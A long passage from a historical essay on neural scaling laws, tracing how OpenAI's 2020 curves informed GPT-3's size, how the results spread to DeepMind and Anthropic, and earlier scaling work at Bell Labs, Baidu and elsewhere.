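Brown and colleagues gave the most direct evidence that the curves mattered. They credited Kaplan and McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about the model and its data. The word "initially" places the prediction near the start of the project. Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the paper, so this is partly their own account of their importance, but Sutskever, Radford and 27 others were also authors.

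The scaling laws also influenced GPT-3's design. Brown and colleagues wrote that, because of the 2020 analysis, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They compared one of their smaller models, which had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with Facebook's language model RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large took about the same compute to train, but it had 355 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The team also used the gradient noise scale from the 2018 paper to help choose batch sizes, and chose the network's shape to suit the hardware because the 2020 results suggested that shape hardly mattered.

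If OpenAI trained at the critical batch size, the 2020 paper's formula for the best model size gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, compared with the 175 billion that GPT-3 has. A separate equation in the paper gives about 280 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion that OpenAI used. Training a model with 310 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens, however, would have taken about two-thirds more compute than GPT-3 did. OpenAI followed the general advice to build a very large model but chose the exact size partly on other grounds, presumably including memory and the time available.

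In a press statement with the same title as the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI said it had set out to make a model ten times larger than any before it. That cannot have been the exact target from the beginning, because Microsoft did not announce the largest earlier model of the ordinary kind, which had 17 billion parameters, until February 2020. In the autumn of 2019 the largest had 11 billion. Either the plan grew, or OpenAI later described it by comparison with the Microsoft model it had surpassed.

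A forecast was especially valuable because OpenAI could afford to train the full model only once. A bug left some test questions in the training text, and Brown and colleagues reported that retraining would have cost too much. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to check the trend. Together these took only about 14% as much compute as the full model. The sceptics who wanted gradual growth got something like it in these smaller models, although the last step was still a thirteenfold increase in parameters.

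One group outside OpenAI had looked at similar evidence and concluded instead that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Doubling the size of a leading model had improved its score by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quoted this conclusion and responded that GPT-3 had scored 76% without any examples, compared with the previous best of 68%. It scored 86% after seeing some examples. A power law with a small exponent shows little improvement over a single doubling, but OpenAI's researchers had followed the curve much further.

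GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI still said in its press statement that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that GPT-3 would need new ideas. This was consistent with the 2020 paper. Its scaling laws gave OpenAI grounds to build GPT-3 but less assurance about going further, because their predictions conflicted at less than three times GPT-3's compute. Amodei told Patel that in 2020 he too wondered whether reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than even larger models.

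The case that the scaling laws caused the decision is strongest for the size of that step. OpenAI would have wanted to build a larger model even without the curves, because of Sutskever's and Amodei's earlier beliefs and GPT-2's success. But while other laboratories went from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, OpenAI went to 175 billion. It is hard to see how Amodei could have defended such a jump to sceptical colleagues with only GPT-2's bad French as evidence.

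### The reasons they gave

Amodei and his allies defended the plan as a contribution to safety. They wanted to train AI systems using human judgements of their answers, but weak models could not follow instructions well enough for this to be informative. *What just happened?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who later told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that after struggling for a while, the team thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

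OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model could be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei also argued, and Altman agreed, that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have time to study it before competitors caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

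This argument depended on OpenAI keeping the model and the method to itself for a while, but OpenAI published the laws in January 2020, described GPT-3 in May and offered outside developers access in June. According to Hao, Amodei and others came to feel that Altman had let them believe they had a say over the release when he had already decided. That may explain the early release, but not the publications, which members of Amodei's team wrote. Ngo, who generally favours open science, counts the scaling-law paper as weak evidence that Amodei was not following a coherent plan.

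Some at OpenAI also believed that another company would build such models if they did not. *AI and Compute* made this plausible by showing how quickly the largest training runs were growing. But that trend came largely from systems for images and games, and did not show that anyone else was about to spend as much on language. Hao concludes that no other company was about to do so, and that the claim of inevitability was wrong. A related argument was that using the available hardware sooner would make progress more gradual. It would reduce the overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let progress jump once someone decided to use it. Paul Christiano, from Amodei's safety team, later recalled this as a fairly common motive in OpenAI's early days.

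Ngo's understanding is that Christiano himself opposed scaling up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and beyond, while Irving favoured it. This is second-hand, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from while he worked there. Brown and colleagues thanked both men for "early discussions of language model scaling", which is compatible with a disagreement between them. If Ngo is right, people who shared a concern about AI disagreed over whether larger models would help, so the concern alone did not lead to GPT-3.

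### Who made GPT-3 possible

The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, at least four of whom trained in physics or biophysics, and its contributions list shows that the work took a range of skills. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop where one participant compared such a model to a particle accelerator, because both need many people with different skills.

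| Step | People it depended on | Part played by the physics-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that one language model could adapt to many tasks | Radford, with Sutskever | None known |
| Building GPT-2 | Radford for the text, Amodei's team for larger models | Shared |
| Predicting the gain from a giant model | Kaplan and McCandlish | Nearly all |
| Proposing and leading GPT-3 | Amodei, backed by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Large |
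| Obtaining the money and chips | Altman and Microsoft | Indirect, through GPT-2 |
| Writing the code to train it | Brown, Mann, Ryder, Dhariwal, Ziegler, Wu, Child, Chen, Gray and Amodei | Small |
| Preparing the text | Mann and Radford | None known |
| Running the cluster | Chess, Berner and four others | None known |

The engineering was a large part of the achievement. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 chip holds at most 32. Storing the parameters would fill eleven chips, and training needs several times more memory for the corrections and intermediate results. Brown and colleagues therefore split individual matrix multiplications between chips and placed different layers on different chips. The chips then had to exchange results constantly without spending most of their time waiting. The curves were no help with this work. Brown, the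 paper's first author, is listed as a contributor to both the training code and the main experiments.

To build GPT-3's training text, Mann and Radford started with 45 terabytes of compressed web pages and kept 570 gigabytes. They filtered the text with a program that favoured pages resembling those in OpenAI's earlier collection. They also removed near-duplicates, added books and Wikipedia, and sampled the better sources more often during training.

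Amodei's role is the hardest to classify. Brown and colleagues wrote that he "designed and led the research" and also listed him among those who wrote the code and ran the experiments. He had argued for the project, recruited the people who made the forecast and had enough authority to act on it. Most of this came from his position and persistence, and little from his training in physics. Sutskever also believed in scale and held a senior post, so OpenAI would have had an advocate for it without Amodei. But by Hao's account, Amodei demanded to use the whole machine when others wanted to go slowly.

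Kaplan and McCandlish had a narrower role, forecasting the effects of scale, which nobody else at OpenAI is known to have filled. Without them, the company would still have had GPT-2, the chips, a capable engineering team and two senior believers in scale. It would probably have built a larger model in 2020, but perhaps one closer in size to Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. To build a model ten times that size, OpenAI needed the forecast, Amodei's insistence, Brown's engineering and Microsoft's machine. Only the first two came mainly from people trained in physics.

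## How the results spread to other laboratories

GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI, and large language models became an industry only when other companies decided to build them too. Those companies could learn what OpenAI had done by reading its papers, hiring its staff or using its products. The physics-trained researchers contributed mainly to the papers. If the papers led other laboratories to build large models, the whole field might have developed more slowly without these researchers. But if it took a popular product, the people who turned GPT-3 into a chatbot mattered at least as much.

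### What the papers gave away

The 2020 paper gave outsiders a way to estimate what they would gain from a larger model, and advice on how to divide their compute. The GPT-3 paper added evidence that the trend continued much further. It also included the model's size and shape, the amount of training text, and the mix of sources. OpenAI did not release the trained parameters or the code, but a good engineering team could write its own code.

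Anyone with a single chip could check the lower end of the curve. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about eleven hours on one V100 running at a quarter of its top speed. Training GPT-3 took about 260,000 times as many operations. A university group could therefore confirm within weeks that the laws held for small models, but only a few companies could act on them by training much larger ones. Someone first had to convince those companies' executives.

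The best evidence that other laboratories followed the papers is that they repeated OpenAI's mistake of training models on too little text for their size. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, almost exactly matched GPT-3 in size and amount of training text. DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, were much larger but were trained on no more text than GPT-3. Before 2020, developers often trained much smaller models on far more text, as Facebook did with RoBERTa. If the teams had measured the best balance of size and text for themselves, they probably would not all have made the same mistake. They had either taken the 2020 advice or copied GPT-3, which followed it.

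People who say that the 2020 paper changed their minds are harder to find. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* that the paper did a lot to make academic researchers take artificial general intelligence seriously, but he doesn't name any of them. Many researchers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper at first, because the model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but made only moderate gains on standard tests.

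Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Some close observers calculated that a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025 at this rate, and concluded that the trend would soon stop and disappointment would follow. Compute later grew more slowly than OpenAI had reported, which left more room for growth than they expected.

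How people interpreted the curves depended partly on whether they already believed artificial general intelligence was possible. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when it would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. Researchers elsewhere were still debating whether it was possible at all. People who thought it was could see a small, reliable gain from each doubling of compute as progress towards it, while others could see the same gain as an expensive way to improve a test score.

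### Did Amodei try to hold the 2020 paper back?

If the scaling laws paper helped competitors, it matters whether the people who wrote it expected it to. Ngo at first took its publication as evidence against Amodei. In *What just happened?* he praised outsiders who had kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default. A researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became widely known. Ngo understood that Janus had not publicised it. Amodei, Ngo wrote, had been unwilling to hold back even a paper as "directly acceleratory" as the scaling laws paper.

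Ngo withdrew that sentence after readers challenged it in the comments. One commenter wrote that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. The commenter also cited a "well-placed source" who had said some years earlier that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo had any information to the contrary. Ngo replied that he had none and had inferred his claim from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He still could not see how a paper would come out over the team leader's objections, and he suspected that the source was being too charitable.

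A six-month gap between finishing the work and publishing it is plausible. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had finished before a similar study appeared in September 2019, at least four months before their own paper came out in January 2020. Checking and writing can take that long, so the gap alone does not prove that anyone held the paper back. But OpenAI was becoming more secretive at about this time. It kept some projects quiet, had employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

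Even a deliberate delay would leave the motive unclear, since someone who feared a race and someone who wanted to win it would both want to keep the curves from competitors. OpenAI was building GPT-3 during those months and, according to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted to lengthen the company's lead. Waiting until the model was well under way would have helped him do that, whether he wanted the lead for safety or for commercial reasons.

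The claim that Amodei opposed publication altogether rests on one anonymous person's word, which someone else passed on years later. Ngo's doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because a team leader can object to a paper, lose the argument or change his mind, and still put his name to it. Kaplan was a professor and had the usual academic reasons for wanting to publish. On this evidence, OpenAI probably delayed the paper by some months, but nobody has shown what part Amodei played. His authorship is therefore weak support for Ngo's other complaint, that publishing the laws did not fit any coherent plan for safety.

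### Geoffrey Irving and DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving, an OpenAI safety researcher who had favoured scaling up GPT-2, brought the scaling-law paper's main lesson to a competitor, DeepMind, before the paper came out. He joined DeepMind in October 2019, according to Hao's book. He did not co-write the paper.

DeepMind had hardly been working on language. Ngo, who arrived there in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that the few people thinking seriously about general intelligence believed it would need some kind of body. One team trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds, and for a time was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another as evolving animals do. The only language research he remembers from 2018 and 2019 took place in similar game-like settings. The most senior scientists, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis,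 had strong views about which algorithms would matter. They paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2, which owed more to engineering than to new ideas.

A few people at DeepMind did believe in scale. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike, a safety researcher, argued on grounds similar to Amodei's that general intelligence might be about six years away. Almost nobody agreed except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. Leike's forecast turned out to be too early. He had reached his view without seeing OpenAI's curves, but it was not enough to change the company's direction.

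Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage that Ngo quotes, credits Irving with the decisive influence. Hassabis thought that language alone was of limited value because a model trained only on text has no contact with the things words refer to. Irving answered him with a paper called "Language Is Enough". He argued that people are in contact with the world and have put what they know into words, so a model can learn much of that knowledge from text. Mallaby says that Irving rewrote a paper he had first written at OpenAI, while Hao says that he circulated a memo he had brought with him.

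Irving could not tell his new colleagues everything he knew. According to Mallaby, he was aware that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, which would mean more than 15 billion parameters. The smaller models in the GPT-3 paper stop at 13 billion, so either Mallaby's figure is imprecise or OpenAI had trained a model it never described. Irving could still urge DeepMind to hurry, and let his colleagues see that he was convinced, without revealing any measurements.

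The two books differ on what persuaded DeepMind. Mallaby emphasises Irving's arrival, while Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced the laboratory to put more resources into language. They can both be right, because Irving made the argument in late 2019 and the release of GPT-3 some months later showed that it was sound. During 2020, Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which the company described in December 2021.

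Irving then led work on the chatbot Sparrow, which his team trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, including Amodei and Brown, had tried this method on simpler tasks in 2017. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Hassabis said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and that without it the raw models were not very interesting to talk to. Sparrow later contributed to Gemini, Google's main family of models.

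Irving's move to DeepMind makes it less likely that holding back the 2020 paper would have kept DeepMind out of this work for long. He joined three months before OpenAI published the paper, and he could justify the work with the safety argument for stronger models that he had used at OpenAI. Later, explaining why he had joined the British government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI in general. He thought the arguments for doing it were right in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

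### The founders of Anthropic

The group that founded Anthropic in 2021 took most of the method with them to a new laboratory, whereas Irving had taken an argument to an established one. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Brown all went to Anthropic, and Henighan followed. They still needed money and chips, but they did not have to rediscover anything or persuade sceptical managers.

The first investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who both gave heavily to AI safety. Tallinn has said that the company would have raised as much without them, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders avoided venture capital because they did not want the search for profit to shape their early strategy. He has been criticised for investing, so he has a reason to think his money made little difference. Still, other groups that left OpenAI have since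 raised venture capital without trouble.

Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. McCandlish was its chief technology officer until October 2025, when he became chief architect.

All seven founders named in Anthropic's 2026 filing helped write *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which discusses the scaling laws as a policy question. It describes large models as predictable in their loss but unpredictable in their particular skills and outputs. The paper attributes the rapid development of such models to this overall predictability combined with the useful abilities that kept appearing, and it lists Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG alongside GPT-3.

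A company that doubles its budget knows roughly how far the loss will fall, and experience suggests that some valuable skill will come with it. This makes the spending less risky for an investor, even though nobody can say what the skill will be. However, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* is limited as evidence about rivals' motives, because its authors included the people who had found the laws, and they were giving their own opinion of the laws' importance. Still, they had little to gain from linking their earlier discovery to a rush that they thought hard to control, since Anthropic presented itself as the careful company.

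Anthropic also built its own assistant. Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that Anthropic's first paper presented the work as research on making AI systems helpful, honest and harmless, but that the company had to create a general assistant before it could study one. The founders replied in the paper that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because no system was capable enough to study, but that large language models had removed that excuse. Amodei's group had made a similar argument for building GPT-3.

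### Responses to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers an interface to GPT-3, so executives who had ignored the papers could see the model for themselves. It impressed people in a way that the benchmark scores had not. OpenAI did not change the model, but within about half a year the GPT-3 paper had won an award at one of the field's main conferences, and researchers who had dismissed the result were saying it had been obvious.

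Admiration did not immediately lead to investment. Hao's *Empire of AI* compares what the main competitors did after the interface opened with what they did after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Company | After the GPT-3 interface | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, its head of research, proposed pooling compute to train one giant model, but its leaders did not adopt the plan | Declared a "code red" and merged Google Brain with DeepMind |
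| DeepMind | Gave more resources to language models | Became part of Google DeepMind, which built Gemini |
| Meta | Researchers asked for resources, were turned down and put together their own | Mark Zuckerberg turned the whole company towards generative AI |
| Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu | Added large models to their existing research | Chinese companies and investors began paying for enormous models |

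Laboratories waited for different reasons. At Meta, the chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disliked OpenAI's reliance on sheer size and expected it to reach its limits soon. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in his country, however good, could have got a billion dollars for a technology without explaining clearly what it would look like and what it would be for. ChatGPT later made both clear.

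Google had particular reason to be embarrassed, because its own researchers had invented the Transformer. But some of its staff thought the models were already too large. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its research on AI ethics, co-wrote a paper on the question "How big is too big?" and lost her job in the dispute that followed. Google therefore hesitated for several reasons, not only because it failed to understand the scaling curves.

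Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, put "unqualified sums" into scaling until after ChatGPT. That claim depends on the word "unqualified", because competitors were building very large models well before then. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Google's executives had not yet reorganised the company around giant models, but its PaLM model, described in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out at about eight times GPT-3's compute.

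Fortune reported that more than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, a number Facebook had taken ten months to reach. Until then, AI had improved much everyday software but excited few people outside the industry.

Size alone did not make ChatGPT popular. OpenAI had already used human feedback to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions, and its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison may favor the smaller model because OpenAI had trained it on the same raters' preferences. But a curve of loss against compute would not have predicted a gain in usefulness from a model less than a hundredth of the size.

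Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees in *What just happened?*. He cites the raters' preferences and the early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which he says was not trained on human feedback and often gave unhinged replies. Whoever is right, this step depended on people other than the four physics-trained authors. Schulman had been working on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could search the web, and much of its code was reused in ChatGPT. One member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

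### Which event moved the rivals

ChatGPT came out almost three years after the scaling-law paper and two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. Companies learned to build such models in less time than that. Gopher appeared about eighteen months after the GPT-3 paper, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all developed similar assistants. Safety researchers from the OpenAI circle helped develop all three.

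A commenter on Ngo's essay had heard that Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up an AI race. Amodei has said the same in an interview, though the commenter wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. Ngo credits Anthropic for the decision. If the story is true, Anthropic's restraint did not keep such a product off the market, because OpenAI released ChatGPT.

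The delay before the heavy spending therefore had more to do with doubts about demand than with a lack of knowledge. Executives could use the curves to predict that a larger model would have a lower loss, but not whether anybody would pay for it, and in 2020 that was the more important question for a company with other uses for its chips. GPT-3's interface showed that there was demand among a small number of developers, and ChatGPT showed that there was demand among the public. Investment then became far larger. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the first nine months of 2025, according to a figure Ngo cites, investment in AI accounted for 39% of the growth of the American economy.

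The papers and the people who moved still affected how rivals responded to ChatGPT. Google could answer it within months because it already had PaLM, Gopher and Sparrow, and teams who knew how to train them. If the earlier results had stayed inside OpenAI, its rivals would have been just as alarmed in December 2022 but much further behind. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan had all left OpenAI by the time it released ChatGPT, which set off the spending.

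## Who else had found the laws, or was close

Several groups had measured similar curves before OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. If those groups worked independently of the four physicists, someone else would probably have found the laws. The decision to build a giant model is a separate matter. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were enlarging their language models in 2019, but none published a curve to justify the size.

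### Early learning curves

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories designed a new network for reading handwritten digits and had to decide whether to train it for three weeks. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues showed in *Learning Curves* (1993) how to predict the result from shorter runs.

They compared a network's error on its training examples with its error on new ones. As the number of examples, D, grows, the first error rises, the second falls, and both approach the same value, a. They assumed that both follow a power law:

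test error = a + b/D^α

training error = a − b/D^α

Adding the two gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/D^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose that after training on 10,000 examples, a network gets 3% of new digits and 1% of its training digits wrong. Then a is 2% and b/D^α is 1%. If α is one half, four times as many examples will halve b/D^α, so the test error at 40,000 examples should be 2.5%.

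The researchers used three measurements to predict that the new network, trained on all 60,000 digits, would make fewer than half as many errors as the older design. They then ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction. Their theory came from statistical mechanics, and at least two of the five, Sara Solla and Lawrence Jackel, had doctorates in physics. So 27 years before the 2020 paper, physicists were using small networks to decide whether to train on more data. But Cortes and colleagues varied only the amount of data, and their networks classified digits instead of predicting text.

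*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied the question in text. Its programs chose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". Ordinary text already contains the right answer, so the training data cost nothing. Most language researchers still trained on a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were available online. Banko and Brill used up to a billion. They tested several learning methods, but none was a large neural network, and the task was much narrower than predicting the next word.

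Not everyone who looked at such data saw a power law. In 2017, Google researchers trained image classifiers on 300 million pictures and concluded that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A logarithm and a power law with a small exponent look alike over a short range, but they give different forecasts far beyond it.

### Baidu's measurements

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) came much closer to OpenAI's result. Its nine authors worked at Baidu's laboratory in California and published it 25 months before the 2020 paper. One of them, Greg Diamos, had urged Baidu to hire Amodei.

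For each task, they took a leading type of network and cut its training data into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they then searched for the model size that best predicted unseen examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time, spread over many chips. In every task, the error fell as a power law once the models had enough data to do better than guessing.

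Two years later, in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used these curves to forecast what it would take to reach ambitious targets. For word prediction, the target was a loss of 2.48 per word, near the estimated limit for English. The best model they considered had a loss of 3.37. The table combines the two studies.

| Task | Exponent for data | Fall in error from ten times the data | Extra data needed for the target | Parameters needed |
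|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14% | 100 times | 23.8 billion |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19% | 971 times | 146 billion |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 750 times | 18.9 billion |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 33 times | 727 million |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 81 times | 732 million |

The language exponents are close to the 0.095 that OpenAI later found for tokens, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are not far above the forecast for characters. Someone at Baidu could therefore have predicted in 2019 that much better language models would need tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

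The 2017 study also found that a better network design shifted the whole curve down but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent. When the language models drifted above the line on larger datasets, the team took this as a sign that the settings were wrong, and retuning usually closed much of the gap. Seven years later, Porian and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their corrections to OpenAI's work.

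The forecast included a hardware plan. On one chip similar to Nvidia's V100, a single pass through the data would take 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. Hestness and colleagues worked out how to cut the time for a more efficient version of the word model to about a week with 2,048 chips, by dividing the examples among groups of four chips and spreading the network's layers across each group.

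Yet Baidu did not build the model, and the forecast helps explain why its readers did not either. It assumed recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and make poor use of thousands of chips. It recommended chips with more memory for these networks, just as language researchers were abandoning recurrent networks for the Transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage together. The 2020 paper compared the two types of network and found that the Transformer reached a lower loss.

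Baidu's researchers also had a narrower use in mind for language models. In an interview with Connected Social Media, Diamos recalled that speech recognition systems used them "basically as a spell check", so a lower loss meant fewer mistakes in a transcript. By the time the forecast appeared, GPT-1 and GPT-2 had shown that language models could do many other tasks, which gave OpenAI a much better reason to pay for a large one.

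The Baidu studies also did not explain how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. They found that the best model size grows more slowly than the data, so a word model eight times as large would need about twenty times as much text. OpenAI estimated about five times as much, and DeepMind's later correction implies roughly eight. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Baidu team looked for the model that best fitted each dataset, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

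Greg Diamos's speaker biography for MWC Barcelona credits him with discovering scaling laws two years before OpenAI. The dates support this claim for power laws in data across many kinds of neural network, though Bell Labs had used such a law for digit recognition in 1993, and Hestness was the first author of the Baidu study. The dates do not support the claim for compute, which Baidu's team treated as a requirement to calculate afterwards.

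### A joint law in 2019

Four months before OpenAI published, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) combined model size and the amount of data in a single law. The team of four, mainly at universities, had started from Baidu's results. They pointed out that Baidu's team had to search through large models to find the best one, whereas a useful law should predict a large model's error from small models.

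They trained networks on six collections of images and three of text. For each, they varied the number of parameters up to 16,384-fold and the amount of data up to 64-fold, and fitted 42 to 49 combinations with

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and E the error that neither can remove. A further adjustment made very small models level off at random guessing. DeepMind used the same basic formula in 2022 to correct OpenAI's advice.

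To test the law, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of the larger ones. The predictions were wrong by an average of 4.5% for photographs from ImageNet and 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million words from Wikipedia.

They even derived a rule for spending compute. The cheapest way to reach a given error is to choose N and D so that

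αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Thirty months later, DeepMind applied the same condition in its third method. OpenAI's advice was less accurate, but OpenAI gave figures for language models and supported them with a much wider range of measurements.

OpenAI trained at a much larger scale than Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose biggest language model was a Transformer with 41 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. One pass through its 100 million words of training data takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. The same calculation for OpenAI's largest model and dataset gives about 8,000 times as many. A reader in 2019 who wanted to know whether the trend would continue to 100 billion parameters had far more reason to trust OpenAI's measurements.

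The researchers also kept the learning rate and other settings the same at every size, which they acknowledged as a limitation. Fixed settings later turned out to be one cause of OpenAI's mistaken exponent, so a larger version of the researchers' study might have repeated part of the mistake.

| Study | What the law covered | Transformers? | Rule for dividing compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Data | No | No |
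| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Data; others saw the power law later | No | No |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Data, and the model size to match | No | No |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Data and model size together | One, up to 41 million parameters | A formula, without a worked budget |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Data, model size, compute and training steps | Yes, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Yes, but it favoured models that were too large |

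### Larger models without a published curve

While these groups measured, others simply built bigger models. The table gives the largest version of each.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
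| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion, only partly used for each token |

The models had different purposes. BERT learned to fill in missing words and was mainly useful for classifying text or finding answers in it. T5 treated every language task as turning one piece of text into another. Nvidia built Megatron largely to show that its chips could train a very large network, and Turing-NLG continued text much as GPT-2 did.

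OpenAI's rivals were already growing their models quickly, but by early 2020 they were taking much smaller steps. The largest ordinary model outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold in the 16 months between BERT and Turing-NLG. About four-fifths of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came in a single jump to Megatron after GPT-2 had appeared. The next two increases were about a third and then about a half. OpenAI's models grew thirteenfold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, then more than a hundredfold to GPT-3.

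Counting parameters exaggerates OpenAI's lead over Google. GPT-3 had sixteen times as many parameters as Google's T5, but training it took nearly ten times as much compute. Google trained T5 on about a trillion tokens, over three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. T5 has separate halves for reading input and writing output, so each token passes through only about half its parameters. Training it therefore took roughly 6 × 5.5 billion × 1 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²², operations.

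Google's researchers had also studied how best to use more compute. In the T5 paper, they supposed they had four times as much, and they compared a larger model, longer training, larger batches and a combination of several models. All of these helped, and a larger model generally helped more than longer training alone. But a single fourfold increase could not show the shape of a curve, and it gave them little basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase.

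The small gains from one model to the next could also discourage people. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron, and the small improvement had led one group outside OpenAI to reject further growth by orders of magnitude.

GShard, another kind of large model, translated 100 languages into English. Many of its layers contained up to 2,048 small networks, called experts. It sent each token to at most two experts in each of these layers, so most of its 600 billion parameters were not used for any given token. Google trained it in four days on 2,048 of its own processors. GShard therefore does not show that Google was ready to pay for a model as expensive as GPT-3.

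Google had wanted enormous models for years. In 2017 its researchers built a mixture-of-experts network with up to 137 billion parameters and, as Hestness and colleagues noted, hoped to train a trillion parameters on a trillion words. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls GPT-3 the largest neural network ever trained by over an order of magnitude, which is true only if mixture-of-experts networks are excluded. Google had the chips, but used them mainly for designs that added parameters without adding much compute.

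### How independent were they?

Many of the people across these groups had worked at Baidu. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai et al., 2015) had already reported a power law for speech recognition. With a model of fixed size, the error fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. Amodei is listed first among the paper's 34 authors only because the list is alphabetical.

Diamos and Sharan Narang worked on both that paper and the 2017 study. The 2017 team cited the speech result as a forerunner and reused the Deep Speech 2 design and its nearly 12,000 hours of recordings. Amodei was not an author of the 2017 study, having left Baidu around two years before it came out. His memories of improving the speech system suggest that he may have helped start the idea there, but any of several colleagues could have done so too. Even without him, the laboratory had the data and the chips, and its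 researchers were interested in larger models.

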